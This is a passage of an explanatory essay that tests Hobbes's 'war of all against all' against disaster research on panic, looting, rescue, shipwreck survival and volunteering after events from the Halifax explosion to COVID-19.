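# Do disasters produce a war of all against all? The evidence from disaster research

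## What does the "war of all against all" predict about disasters?

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes used the phrase "war of all against all" for the condition of people who live without an authority strong enough to keep the peace. Many people now use it for their expectation that neighbours will turn on one another after an earthquake, flood or hurricane, once the police are gone and the shops are empty. The Hobbesian model is the general form of this expectation, that people will live in mutual fear and readiness to fight when no authority can enforce peace.

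Sociologists have studied behaviour in disasters since the early twentieth century, and most of them report something close to the opposite of a war of all against all, with little panic, limited looting and a lot of mutual help. Criminologists and economists have since found exceptions. How much these exceptions matter depends on what the model predicts, and Hobbes's own argument is much more careful than the popular version of it.

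### Hobbes's argument

Hobbes's argument, in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), starts from equality. People differ in strength and wit, but not by enough to make anyone safe, because the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. People with roughly equal abilities have roughly equal hopes of getting what they want, so when two of them want something only one can have, they become enemies. Someone who plants a field or builds a house can expect others to come "with forces united" to take it, and whoever takes it faces the same danger from others.

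Hobbes names three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain. Distrust, which he calls "diffidence", makes them attack for safety. Glory makes them attack for reputation, often over trifles such as a word or a smile.

Hobbes's argument rests mainly on distrust and does not assume that everyone is aggressive. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their security requires. Others would gladly live quietly, but they cannot hold out for long by defence alone while the conquerors grow stronger. So they also have reason to strike first, which Hobbes calls "anticipation" and considers the most reasonable way to make oneself secure. A population of mostly peaceable people can therefore end up fighting if nobody can tell who the dangerous ones are and no one has the power to punish attacks.

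Hobbes defines war more broadly than usual, as "the known disposition" to fight for as long as people have no assurance to the contrary. He compares it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Under such a threat nobody farms, builds or trades, because nobody can count on keeping what they produce. Hobbes describes life in these conditions as "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

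Hobbes appeals to experience to persuade readers who doubt his reasoning. He points out that people lock their doors at night and their chests by day, even with laws and armed officers to protect them. He also cites the native peoples of America, who he supposed had no government beyond the family. That was false as a general statement. His better example, and the one closest to a disaster, is civil war, which shows how people live after losing a peaceful government.

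The same people can get out of the war, because they fear death, want comfort, and can see by reasoning that they should seek peace. In chapter 14 Hobbes adds that each should give up the claim to take whatever he likes if others are willing to do the same, since giving it up alone would make him prey. Cooperation therefore depends on assurance that others will cooperate.

Hobbes's argument predicts war when there is no longer a power that can punish, so a disaster's physical damage matters only insofar as it causes that loss. A flooded town with working patrols does not meet this condition, and it is hard to say whether any disaster removes the state for long enough to meet it. Help given to strangers with no assurance of anything in return counts against Hobbes, but help within a family or among allies does not, because he allows for both families and confederacies. He also counts readiness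 to fight as war, so a street where every household sits up with a gun would support him even if nobody fires.

### The thin veneer

A cruder idea, often attributed to Hobbes, is that civilisation is a thin coating over savagery and a sudden shock strips it off. In *Death and Resurrection in the Early Cold War*, the historian Ghamari-Tabrizi quotes an example from Philip Wylie's 1954 novel *Tomorrow!*, in which a crowd maddened by an air-raid siren swarms over stalled cars "like ants" and tramples people to death. In *The Politics of Producing Social Science Disaster Knowledge*, Stehrenberger points to earlier writers such as Gustave Le Bon, who described crowds as herds in which the animal instincts of lowly people take over. Stehrenberger calls this picture deeply classist and racialised.

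In *Images of Disaster Behavior*, the American sociologists Quarantelli and Dynes (1971) describe six parts of the popular image of disasters. In this image, people panic, and those who don't are too dazed to cope. Local organisations are overwhelmed, partly because their own staff are in no state to work. Looting and other crime break out. Morale collapses and residents prepare to leave. Finally, the whole community may slide into chaos unless someone takes drastic measures. Quarantelli and Dynes argue that all six parts rest on the assumption that personality and social cohesion are always "fragile and brittle" and break down in a crisis. They think the image is mostly wrong, and researchers in their field came to use the term "disaster myths" for such widespread beliefs about behaviour in disasters that field studies did not support.

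Very little of this comes from Hobbes. The people he describes think clearly, and they fight because they have thought about their position. He says he is not accusing human nature, since the passions "are in themselves no sin". Dazed and passive victims fit his argument only as easy targets for others.

The two ideas also predict different behaviour. If civilisation is a veneer, people should turn wild at the moment of greatest shock, whether or not the police can still act. If Hobbes is right, trouble should build as people lose confidence that anyone will restrain the others, and ease when a credible authority or agreement returns. A stampede out of a burning theatre is some evidence for the veneer idea but has little bearing on Hobbes's argument. A neighbourhood that calmly arms itself against the next one fits Hobbes better than the veneer idea. Much of the research has addressed the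 popular mixture of the two, so a finding against the mixture is not always a finding against Hobbes.

### Predictions that can fail

The model is worth testing only if some possible observation would count against it. Five predictions cover most of what people mean when they invoke it. All five concern the emergency period, the hours to weeks around impact before recovery and rebuilding begin, though the last also extends beyond it.

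- People will panic. Panic here means flight driven by acute fear in which people disregard others and their ordinary social ties. Fast flight alone is not panic. If families leave together and stop to help strangers, the prediction fails.
- Theft will become general. Looting means taking goods from premises left unprotected by a crisis, and it makes a difference whether people take water and food or televisions. The prediction fails if looting is rare, or if most of it consists of necessities that nobody could buy.
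- Violence between strangers will rise above its usual level for that place and time of year.
- People will refuse to help anyone outside their own household or group. Widespread prosocial behaviour towards strangers, such as rescue, sharing and shelter, would refute this.
- Conduct will get worse the longer the authorities are absent. If people are still cooperating after weeks without effective policing, the prediction is in trouble.

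The prediction that people will panic comes more from the veneer idea than from *Leviathan*. The prediction that things will get worse over time is the most distinctly Hobbesian, because distrust takes time to spread and Hobbes says that war consists in "a tract of time".

All five predictions have stronger and weaker versions. In the strong version, most people fight most others, or stand ready to. Weaker versions claim only that some kinds of crime rise in some places, that a small minority turns predatory while everyone else behaves well, or that people grow more suspicious but do no more about it than lock their doors. A rise in burglary in one city supports a weak version but gives almost no support to the strong one. A hundred accounts of neighbours digging each other out of rubble are strong evidence against general war, but they are little help in estimating the burglary rate. Some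 of the disagreement between early disaster researchers and their later critics seems to come from this difference between versions. The early researchers argued mainly against the strong version, and the critics have mainly found support for weak ones, so both can be right.

### Disaster, catastrophe and civil disturbance

Testing these predictions also requires distinguishing disasters from everyday emergencies and catastrophes. A disaster overwhelms a community's normal routines while help from outside remains available. In an everyday emergency, such as a house fire, the fire brigade can cope with little help from the public. A catastrophe is so large that most of the built environment, local government and nearby sources of help fail together. Peek, Wachtendorf and Meyer, in *Sociology of Disasters* (2021), treat these categories as ideal types, so an event need not show every feature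 of its category. They would class the COVID-19 pandemic as a catastrophe although it did negligible damage to buildings.

Quarantelli illustrated the distinction with figures in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay he wrote for the Social Science Research Council after Hurricane Katrina. The 1985 Mexico City earthquake was a major disaster, but it destroyed less than two per cent of the city's housing at worst, and people who lost their homes moved in with friends and relatives elsewhere in the metropolitan area. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90 per cent of the homes on St. Croix in the US Virgin Islands, so few people had relatives nearby who could take them in. Some 12,000 people went to the horse races on the afternoon of the 1994 Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles, whereas a catastrophe interrupts nearly all of a community's daily life at once.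 A catastrophe may also kill local officials or prevent them from working, and neighbouring towns compete for aid because they have been hit too.

An ordinary disaster leaves most of the surrounding society intact, including its police, and residents know that help is on the way. Good behaviour under those conditions is weaker evidence against the Hobbesian model than good behaviour in a catastrophe. Quarantelli held that individuals react in much the same way in both, at least around the time of impact, and that the large differences appear among organisations and governments. If so, findings from smaller events apply to catastrophes more than the difference in conditions would suggest, though his claim covers only the period around impact.

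A civil disturbance is a riot or similar outbreak that arises from conflict between groups rather than from a physical hazard. According to *Disaster Research*, an encyclopedia entry from the late 1990s, most researchers keep such events separate from disasters because nobody in a flood is trying to cause the damage. Looting also takes a different form in riots. The separation makes sense for studying what physical destruction does to people. But if researchers reclassified an event as a conflict whenever its victims began to fight, the remaining disasters would look peaceful because the violent ones had been removed. The fair procedure is to classify events by how they began and then count any violence that follows, including violence between groups.

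### How the research began

Samuel Henry Prince, a doctoral student at Columbia University, wrote the first English-language social science dissertation on a disaster, the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship in the harbour of Halifax, Nova Scotia. Prince collected observations and interviews in the aftermath, and his 1920 dissertation already covered mutual aid, rumour, blame, and the breakdown and return of social order, as Peek and colleagues recount. Only scattered studies followed over the next two decades.

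Sustained disaster research began with the prospect of nuclear war. American surveys of bombed cities had already produced unexpected results. Ghamari-Tabrizi writes that the US Strategic Bombing Survey found that German civilians worked efficiently as long as they had the physical means of production. In Hiroshima, crowds fled the fires, and thousands came back the next day to look for relatives and friends. Military planners still doubted that American civilians would hold up under a surprise attack.

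In October 1948 a smog of industrial gases settled over the town of Donora, Pennsylvania, killing 20 people and sickening more than 7,000. The Army Chemical Corps wanted to know how the townspeople had reacted, including those who developed symptoms without direct exposure to the fumes. Its medical chief, John Wood, approached the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) at the University of Chicago about a field study. The group that met to discuss it decided it was too late, because people's recollections would no longer be reliable by the time NORC had recruited and trained interviewers. Wood instead asked for a standing plan that would let a trained team leave for the next disaster at once.

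NORC's plan listed the control of panic first among the elements of efficient disaster control. It also included the question of what "aggressions and resentments" would emerge among victims. Its rationale was that all disasters share constant elements, so researchers could study tornadoes and factory explosions to learn how civilians would behave under attack. Ghamari-Tabrizi calls this the "Grand Analogy". By 1954, when the NORC group disbanded, its members had interviewed more than 1,000 people involved in 70 disasters, according to Stehrenberger (2014), a German-language history of the field.

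Quarantelli, Dynes and a third sociologist, Eugene Haas, founded the Disaster Research Center (DRC) at Ohio State University in 1963, and it moved to the University of Delaware in 1985. Its first question was also about war. According to a 2024 University of Delaware account, the US Office of Civil Defense had asked the three sociologists how people might behave in a nuclear showdown, and their work soon expanded to storms, industrial accidents and other hazards.

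Military officials seem to have expected people to panic, turn aggressive or freeze, judging from the questions they wanted answered. The researchers told them otherwise, so it is hard to argue that the sponsors bought the result. But the funding did shape the choice of cases. Stehrenberger argues that researchers picked events resembling a nuclear strike, with sudden destruction confined to a definite place and time, and kept doing so after civilian money arrived. Charles Fritz, one of the field's pioneers, built the same limits into his influential 1961 definition of a disaster as "an event concentrated in time and space". The field largely left out famines, epidemics and slow economic collapse.

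### Methods and their weak points

Quarantelli (1988), in *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings*, describes the fieldwork. Researchers train in advance, carry prepared interview guides and wait on standby. They travel before impact if a warning allows it, and otherwise try to arrive during the event or within hours of it. On site they interview survivors and officials, check the accounts against one another, watch what people do, and collect documents such as emergency dispatch recordings, organisations' logs and official statistics. They also survey the affected population. Quarantelli's 1997 chapter on the DRC's methods counts more than 450 field studies between 1963 and 1989, and *The Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware* (2019) reports about 700 quick-response deployments.

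Quarantelli did not think disasters were unusually hard to study. Survivors are often willing to talk and have time to do so, officials are easier to reach than usual, and people remember a disaster more vividly than routine events. He considered the data as valid as those from any other fieldwork using the same techniques. That seems right for questions such as who dug whom out of a collapsed house, where several witnesses can confirm the story. It is less convincing for theft or assault, which offenders have reason to hide and victims may not mention to a stranger. William Anderson, for a long time the field's only leading Black scholar, noted in 1970 that a researcher's race affected what some interviewees would say.

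Most of the cases are American. Quarantelli acknowledged this and added that the other countries with comparable studies, such as Canada, Japan and Australia, were also rich, urban and industrial. Most disasters happen in poorer places, many of which have weaker police even before a disaster. The encyclopedia entry *Disaster Research* nevertheless lists the predominance of prosocial over antisocial behaviour among the patterns that appear to be universal, although it describes the comparative research behind that judgement as limited.

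Researchers work quickly after a disaster because memories fade, crowds disperse and organisations tidy up their records. Michaels, in *Perishable Information, Enduring Insights*, warns against treating quick-response research as a special method, because researchers might then excuse lower standards of rigour. Early teams may also have missed things because of their outlook. Peek and colleagues describe a "good news" frame that took hold in the field's first decades, partly to counter disaster myths, and that obscured harms which later studies documented, including violence against women and discrimination against minorities.

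Researchers also rarely have a baseline. They need to know the normal level of crime to say whether it rose or fell, but a team that arrives after a storm has no interviews from the week before. Police records offer a rough comparison, but a disaster changes how crime is recorded as well as how people behave. Officers busy with rescue write fewer reports, and residents who have fled can neither commit local crimes nor report them. Quarantelli conceded that relaxed enforcement could account for part of the fall in recorded crime he saw in disasters. But he doubted that it could explain a drop across most categories, and he noted that surveys of residents showed no surge in victims either. He also recognised that a missing baseline can make crime appear to have risen when it hasn't. Where theft is common in ordinary times, a high rate after a disaster may be normal.

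Researchers have tested the last of the five predictions the least. Field teams concentrated on the emergency period, when outside help was arriving or on its way, so they had few chances to watch distrust build up over months in a place with no effective authority.

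## Do people panic when disaster strikes?

The idea that panic involves disregard for other people, and not just fast flight, comes in large part from a definition Quarantelli published in 1954. Later researchers have either used it or argued with it. He described panic as an acute fear reaction marked by loss of self-control and followed by "non-social and non-rational flight", as worded in a conference talk on evacuation by Ma, Wang and Larrañaga (2011). In such flight a parent might leave a young child behind, but people do not set out to hurt anyone.

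Quarantelli thought people panic only under an unusual combination of circumstances. They must face a sudden threat to their lives in a confined space and feel alone, with nobody nearby who can help. They must also believe that they may be trapped because the ways out are closing, yet still hope to get through in time. Quarantelli (2001) explains in *The Sociology of Panic* that people in a collapsed coal mine or a sunken submarine do not panic, because they see no way out.

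A nightclub fire can produce this combination within a minute, but a flood or earthquake that strikes a whole town seldom does. Fires are therefore a much harder test of the view that panic is rare.

### Fires and bombs

A fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club, a large nightclub in Kentucky, killed 165 people on Memorial Day weekend in 1977. The sociologist Clarke lists it among the cases where one might have expected panic, and it met Quarantelli's conditions about as well as any real event could. Norris Johnson, partly with William Feinberg, studied the escape of 1,215 patrons from the club's Cabaret Room. Aguirre (2025) summarizes their findings in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, a review of this research. Patrons were warned to leave, and then the escape routes dwindled as the fire grew. Where locked doors forced people to turn back against the flow, some pushed, yelled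 and jumped over tables. Even then, most people stayed orderly, and helping was more common than aggression. Some patrons went back into the burning building to look for relatives. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, a set of recommendations for emergency planners, reports that elderly and infirm people got more help than the able-bodied.

Some people seem to have died because of this loyalty. Feinberg and Johnson found that people in larger groups were more likely to die, with a correlation of 0.79. Aguirre's team found a similar pattern in the 2003 fire at the Station nightclub in West Warwick, Rhode Island, where toxic smoke filled the building in under a minute and 100 of the 465 people inside died. Most of the women were near the dance floor waiting for the show, while the men they had come with were at the bar on the other side. When the fire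 started, these couples looked for each other through the smoke, and some nearby exits went unused. People who had come alone had the lowest death rate, and groups of four or more had the highest. Aguirre suspects that members of large groups searched for one another and so reached the jammed doors last. Large groups also travelled further through the building, which may explain part of the difference.

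Leaving too late is a related danger. When Aguirre and colleagues studied the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center in New York, they found that people who knew and cared for their workmates took longest to begin leaving. Mawson (2005), in *Understanding mass panic and other collective responses to threat and disaster*, argues that this is typical. People under threat usually seek out familiar people and places, and a group may delay fleeing for so long that its members' lives are at risk.

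Connell analysed first-person accounts in newspapers by survivors of the World Trade Center attack of 11 September 2001. Survivors described going down the stairs in single file, without talking or cutting in line, and passing information and supplies up and down. This evidence is fairly weak because newspapers choose which stories to print, and because most people below the floors that the planes hit had a usable staircase, so Quarantelli's theory would not have predicted panic there.

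In *20 years since the London bombings*, Drury (2025) recalls that after bombers attacked three London Underground trains on 7 July 2005, survivors were on their own for more than 15 minutes before professional rescuers reached them. Drury and colleagues gathered information from about 90 survivors and 56 witnesses. The survivors were mostly commuters who did not know one another, and they felt they were still in danger. They shared water, tied tourniquets, lifted injured people, removed train doors and filed out in order, and some took risks for strangers. Loyalty to friends and family cannot explain this, and Drury attributes it to a sense of common identity that formed among the passengers.

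The researcher D. D. Smith did find panic in an earlier London bombing. Smith was in a crowded room at the Tower of London when a bomb exploded there on 17 July 1974, observed what people did, and interviewed survivors afterwards. Smith judged that 20 of the 80 people in the room panicked and another 20 acted in a confused manner. In one case panic spread from one group to another, although groups also restrained their members and told them when to stop rushing for the exit. Smith's estimate that a quarter of the people in the room panicked is far from the "very rare" panic described in Quarantelli's summary.

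### Shipwrecks

A sinking ship often has too few usable lifeboat places, so if one person takes a seat, another may die. Passenger and crew lists show who lived and who died, so researchers do not have to rely on survivors' memories.

The economists Bruno Frey, David Savage and Benno Torgler compared the Titanic, which took 2 hours and 40 minutes to sink in 1912, with the Lusitania, which sank 18 minutes after a German torpedo hit it in 1915. Each ship carried about 2,000 people and lost just over two thirds of them. In *Titanic vs. Lusitania*, a report for *Time*, Kluger gives their results as differences in survival from a reference group of third-class passengers aged 35 or over travelling without children.

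| Passengers | Titanic | Lusitania |
|---|---|---|
| Children under 16 | about 31% better | 0.7% worse |
| Women aged 16 to 35 | 48.3% better | 10.4% better |
| Men aged 16 to 35 | 6.5% worse | 7.9% better |
| First class | 43.9% better | 11.5% worse |

Young men survived at nearly the same rate as young women on the Lusitania, but at a far lower rate on the Titanic. The three economists attributed the difference to time. They argued that a surge of adrenaline drives people to save themselves for the first few minutes, and that only the Titanic stayed afloat long enough for people to start following social rules again. This is a version of the thin veneer idea in which civilized behavior returns within an hour or two.

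Comparing two ships cannot establish that, because they differed in too many other ways. Live Science's *Titanic vs. Lusitania* reports that the Lusitania tipped so far to one side that half its lifeboats swung out of easy reach and the other half were hard to launch. This favoured the young and strong, whatever anyone intended. The Lusitania's passengers were also travelling in wartime and knew that a great liner could sink.

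Elinder and Erixson (2012), in *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*, assembled records for 18 wrecks between 1852 and 2011, with more than 15,000 people aboard. On the ships other than the Titanic and the Lusitania, 34.6 per cent of men survived, compared with only 17.9 per cent of women. Women had a clear advantage on just two of the 18 ships, the Titanic and the Birkenhead, and a clear disadvantage on 11. Crew members were 18.7 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers, and only 9 of 16 captains went down with their ships. Children appear to have had the lowest survival rate, although only nine wrecks besides the Titanic and the Lusitania had figures for them. Women fared no better relative to men on ships that sank slowly, which leaves the adrenaline theory with little support.

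Elinder and Erixson conclude that "every man for himself" best describes behaviour in these disasters. That goes further than their data, because survival rates show who got off a ship, not what they did to get off. Men are stronger on average, which helps in the corridors and stairways of a listing ship, and they were probably better swimmers for much of the period. They would have survived at a higher rate than women even if everyone had headed for the boats without giving way or pushing. Elinder and Erixson allowed for this by treating only a large disadvantage for women as evidence that men had not let them go first. The gap they found is large, and it probably does mean that men seldom gave up their places to women they did not know, but it does not mean that men trampled them.

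The survival figures for crews are harder to excuse. Crew members know the ship, hear of the danger early and often have emergency training, but they also have a duty to get the passengers off. On the other hand, Elinder and Erixson found that passengers travelling in a group were less likely to survive than those travelling alone. The nightclub fires showed the same pattern, which is hard to explain if people care only about themselves.

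They found that when the captain ordered women and children first, women's survival relative to men's improved by 9.6 percentage points in the fullest version of the analysis. Officers on the Titanic reportedly shot at men who disobeyed, so people may give way because someone with the power to punish them is at the boats, as Hobbes would expect. But outside the famous pair of ships, only three captains gave the order, and a simpler version of the analysis shows almost no effect.

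This evidence supports only a narrower version of the claim that people do not save themselves first. In fires, many people delay their own escape for those they came with, and some die as a result. Strangers also help one another, sometimes at real risk to themselves. When not everyone can be saved, there is little evidence that most people give up their own chance of survival for a stranger, and those with more strength or knowledge are more likely to survive.

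### Is panic rare only by definition?

Quarantelli's definition of panic is narrow. It excludes someone who runs in terror while holding a child's hand. Aguirre argues that studies of evacuations contradict Quarantelli's picture of self-centred flight, because they show people deeply concerned for one another. Quarantelli could answer that those people were not panicking, which was his point. If panic means disregarding others, considerate evacuees are not evidence that he described it wrongly, and panic is rare partly because of how he defines it.

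Mass panic also seems to be rare in an older, looser sense of the word, extreme fear without good cause. The standard example is the American radio play of 1938 about an invasion from Mars. Quarantelli notes that only 12 per cent of the audience even partly believed it was news. The stories of wild flight in the best-known study of the broadcast came from newspapers, not from the study's own survey. Decades later a Swedish station broadcast a fictitious news programme about an accident at a nuclear plant, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. Karl Erik Rosengren and colleagues then surveyed the audience and found that fewer than 10 per cent had believed the programme, fewer than 1 per cent had done anything in response, and nobody had fled.

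If panic includes any pushing and shoving on the way out, some people at the Beverly Hills Supper Club panicked, though they were still a minority. Feinberg and Johnson complained that definitions of "mass panic" leave it unclear whether the term means many individuals panicking or something the crowd does as a whole. The Tower of London had 20 cases of individual panic, but perhaps none of panic by the crowd as a whole.

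Panic is rare in disasters as a whole partly because few disasters trap people in a closing space. The rate of panic among people trapped this way would be more informative, but nobody has a reliable figure for it. Aguirre notes that few social scientists have studied how groups behave while escaping from buildings. The Beverly Hills case suggests that Quarantelli's conditions are not enough to make most people panic, though the Tower of London case suggests they can cause a substantial minority to do so.

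A low rate of panic would be only weak evidence against Hobbes. A family that stays together and shoves everyone else aside is not panicking in Quarantelli's sense, but it behaves as Hobbes would expect. Help between strangers, as on the London trains, is better evidence against him.

### Do survivors flatter themselves?

Few survivors would tell an interviewer that they had stepped on someone to get out. In *Everyone for themselves?*, Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009) therefore used what survivors had seen others do and what help they had received, as well as what they said about themselves. The study covered 21 survivors of 11 emergencies, including the 1989 crush at the Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield and the sinking of the cruise ship Oceanos, whose crew abandoned more than 500 passengers off South Africa in 1991. It also looked for queuing, courtesy and emotional self-control,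 which people have less reason to lie about because they carry less moral weight than rescuing someone.

These precautions reduce boasting, but they cannot correct for who took part. The researchers advertised in national newspapers and then found more interviewees through the people who replied. The sample therefore excludes people who died, and anyone still ashamed of what they had done would probably not have answered the advertisement. Some of the events were also mild tests, such as the evacuation of office towers that nobody attacked. Still, some of the accounts are uncomfortable, including that of a Hillsborough survivor who had to climb over dead bodies to escape.

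Smith's figures from the Tower of London give some support to the sceptics. A researcher who was in the room when the bomb went off reported much more panic than researchers usually report when they collect accounts afterwards. This is a single case, and the event may have been unusual, but the result is what one would expect if later accounts leave out the worst moments.

Patterns of death are better evidence because they depend less on people's honesty. Large groups suffered most in both nightclub fires, which would be hard to explain if their members had just run for the nearest door. For the Beverly Hills fire, *Where the Smoke Was Coming From* (Young, 2024) also draws on police interviews with staff and others who were there, and on maps of their escape routes, one of which shows someone going back in. Witnesses may not be fully honest with the police either, but a researcher can compare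 a claimed route with the building's layout and other people's routes.

### Crushes, unnecessary evacuations and empty shelves

In late 1979, 11 people died in a crowd crush outside the Riverfront Coliseum in Cincinnati before a concert by The Who. The crowd was trying to get in and had nothing to flee from, although news reports often call a fatal crush like this a stampede, as if people had run over one another in terror. Johnson (1987), in *Panic at "The Who Concert Stampede"*, analysed transcripts of interviews with patrons and police who had been on duty, and concluded that panic had not caused the deaths. Cooperation was more common than selfishness, and men tried to help women more often than the reverse.

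Such crushes happen when a crowd is packed so tightly that people lose control over their own movement and pressure passes from body to body. Those at the back keep pressing forward because they cannot see that people in front have fallen. At Hillsborough, the police opened gates and directed supporters into pens that were already overcrowded. At a stadium in Accra, Ghana, in 2001, the crowd really was fleeing police tear gas, but most of the exits were locked and 126 people died. Blaming panic in such cases shifts responsibility from the people who managed the gates to the victims.

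People who evacuate from outside the danger zone are also said to panic. Minutes after planes hit the World Trade Center, hundreds of people hurried out of office buildings at Canary Wharf in London. No attack came there, but nobody in the buildings could know that none would, and leaving risked little compared with staying in a tower that might be hit next. The same reasoning applies to a household that drives away from a chemical leak without being told to. If many households do this, they can block roads that people in greater danger need, so planners have good reason to worry. But the households are being cautious, and they have not abandoned one another.

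"Panic buying" is a misleading name for what emptied supermarket shelves early in the COVID-19 pandemic, since the shoppers were not fleeing. They may not have been hoarding either. Suppose a shop stocks one pack of toilet paper per customer each week, and customers start buying two because they expect to spend more time at home. The shelves will be bare halfway through the week, even though nobody has bought an outrageous amount. Anyone who sees the bare shelves then has a sensible reason to shop early next time, even if they believe the country has plenty of toilet paper.

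Stockpiling is much closer to Hobbes's "anticipation" than to panic. People who would be content with their usual share take more because they cannot count on others to hold back. A limit of one pack per customer can help where appeals for calm fail, because it gives each shopper some assurance that others won't take more.

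## How much do survivors help one another, and how long does it last?

Earthquakes are a good test of the Hobbesian prediction that people will not help outsiders. People trapped in collapsed buildings need others to dig them out, and researchers can find out afterwards who did.

### Who digs people out?

An earthquake struck southern Italy on the evening of 23 November 1980. De Bruycker, Greco and colleagues (1983), in *The 1980 earthquake in southern Italy*, sampled one household in three in seven of the worst-hit villages. The earthquake had trapped 548 of the 3,619 people in the sample, and 192 of them died before anyone could free them. Interviewers asked who had rescued the 159 injured people who later went to a medical centre. People from the same village had freed 90 per cent of them, and people from the same building had freed 76 per cent. Most rescuers used their bare hands, and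 only 5 of the 159 rescues involved a tractor or crane.

Speed mattered more than equipment. Of the trapped people whom rescuers reached on the first day, 88 per cent were alive. That share fell to 35 per cent on the second day and to zero from the fourth day on. Professional teams seldom arrive that fast, so neighbours carry out a high share of rescues partly because other rescuers take longer to get there. That high share does not show how many able-bodied residents did not help.

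The figure for the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, is much less secure. In *Study on Search and Rescue Operations in the 1995 Hanshin-Awaji Earthquake*, Murakami, Takemoto and Sakamoto estimate that residents carried out 67 per cent of the rescues in the city, but nobody had counted the residents' rescues. The researchers assumed that the earthquake had trapped all 3,855 people it killed there and all 14,679 it injured. They then subtracted the rescues by the fire services, police and armed forces, and credited residents with the rest. But many people hurt in earthquakes have cuts or bruises from falling objects and never need digging out. If only half of the injured were trapped, the residents' share drops to 45 per cent, and if only a quarter were, it drops to about 18 per cent.

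A University of Pittsburgh lecture reports that after the 1976 earthquake in Tangshan, China, 200,000 to 300,000 people crawled out of the rubble and then rescued others. Such round numbers can only be rough. The lecture also applies the Italian figure of 90 per cent to all survivors, although it covers only the injured who went to a medical centre. The University of Pittsburgh survival rates for the 1990 Philippine earthquake match the Italian ones day by day, and both sets of results count 333 people rescued alive on the first day, so the Philippine figures are probably the Italian results mislabelled.

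In a survey cited in *Emergent groups and spontaneous volunteers in urban disaster response* (2017), 34 per cent of earthquake victims said that family, neighbours and their own efforts had helped them most just after the earthquake, more than three times the share who named the state. For the first day or two after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, local people did almost all the life-saving work in Sri Lanka and Thailand.

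Ordinary people clearly do much of the early rescue work, and often most of it. But this is fairly weak evidence against Hobbes, who allowed for help within families. People in the same building in an Italian village may well be relatives, and the Kobe estimate doesn't separate relatives from friends and neighbours.

### Volunteers and donations

People who travel to a disaster are a better test, because most of them do not know the victims. Less than three weeks after the Mexico City earthquake of 19 September 1985, interviewers asked 567 residents about themselves and everyone in their households, a total of 2,965 people. *Human Behavior in the Mexico City Earthquake* (Quarantelli 1989) reports that only 9.8 per cent had volunteered in any way, but in a metropolitan area of more than 20 million, that is about two million people. The Mexican writer Carlos Monsiváis, quoted by Worldcrunch,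 estimated roughly one million over two weeks. The survey may have included small favours that Monsiváis would not have counted.

The survey found that upper-class residents volunteered considerably more than lower-class ones in those first weeks, and men more than women. After the first few hours, most volunteers came from outside the most devastated areas. News reports had suggested that the volunteers were poor young people from the damaged neighbourhoods.

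Other disasters have also drawn many volunteers. Tierney (2009), in *Disaster Response*, counts more than 1.2 million people in the volunteer groups that served victims of the Kobe earthquake. Matthewman and Uekusa (2021) note in *Theorizing disaster communitas* that the British government asked in March 2020 for 250,000 volunteers to help people isolated by COVID-19. More than three times as many people offered, though offering takes less effort than turning up.

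Many helpers form new groups on the spot, which sociologists call emergent groups. On 11 September 2001, owners of ferries and other boats organised themselves to carry tens of thousands of stranded people out of Lower Manhattan. After a gas explosion in Guadalajara, Mexico, in the early 1990s, residents went from door to door and searched the debris. They knew who lived in each house and where their neighbours usually were at that time of day, so they knew where to dig. Established organisations improvise as well. *Organizational Response To The Mexico City Earthquake of 1985* describes a decentralised and mostly improvised effort in which organisations had ample resources but struggled to use them quickly.

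Goods arrive along with the people. After the 1917 explosion, Halifax received 1,700 railway cars and five steamers of aid, as well as more than 1,000 offers to adopt orphans. Food, medicine, clothing and heavy equipment from abroad began reaching Mexico City immediately after the first news of the earthquake (Comfort 1986, *International Disaster Assistance in the Mexico City Earthquake*). Researchers call this movement of people and goods towards a disaster "convergence". Tierney writes that it generally grows with the size of the event and that some of it gets in the way. Donors insist on sending things nobody needs, people come out of curiosity, and emergency workers from elsewhere turn up after being told to stay away.

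Two million volunteers are hard to reconcile with the prediction that people will refuse to help outsiders. But most of them lived in places that still had food, electricity and police, and a catastrophe would leave few such places for volunteers to come from.

The influenza pandemic of 1918 is a harder test in one respect, because the danger was almost everywhere and helpers could catch the disease. Auf der Heide's *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* describes untrained volunteers who took food to sick people in tenements and drove nurses on their rounds. Another 1,500 people volunteered as nurses before the American Red Cross had set aside money to pay them. The government was still working, though, so even the pandemic does not meet Hobbes's condition.

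### Fritz's therapeutic community

In *Disasters and Mental Health* (1996), written in 1961, Charles Fritz asked why large disasters produce "such mentally healthy conditions". His answer was the therapeutic community, the temporary solidarity and mutual support that early researchers saw among survivors. *The Therapeutic Community Revisited* (1977) credits the concept to Fritz and another sociologist, Allen Barton.

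Fritz's argument starts from ordinary life, which he considered much worse than people admit. In a passage quoted in Corvus Fugit's *1961* (2019), he claimed that no disaster in American history had caused as much death, pain and privation as a single normal day in the United States. That was an exaggeration, at least for deaths, since about 4,700 Americans died on an average day in 1961 and the Galveston hurricane of 1900 killed at least 6,000. People bear everyday losses separately and mostly in private, and Fritz thought modern societies also fail to give them a sense of belonging to a community.

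A disaster makes danger and loss public, so everyone can see who needs help and why, and there is little shame in asking for it. The threat comes from outside the community and endangers rich and poor together, which makes rank and old quarrels seem less important. Urgent work that almost anyone can do takes people's minds off their private worries. Survivors can also talk to others who have been through the same thing. Fritz thought all this breaks down the isolation of normal life for a while.

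Survivors may not be as healthy as Fritz believed. Bonanno, Brewin and colleagues (2010) found that severe psychological problems rarely affect more than 30 per cent of the adults in a sample, and that the better studies usually report far fewer. So Fritz was right that most people do not break down. But people can avoid severe illness without benefiting from a disaster, and even 10 or 20 per cent of a large city would be a lot of people.

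### Solnit's *A Paradise Built in Hell*

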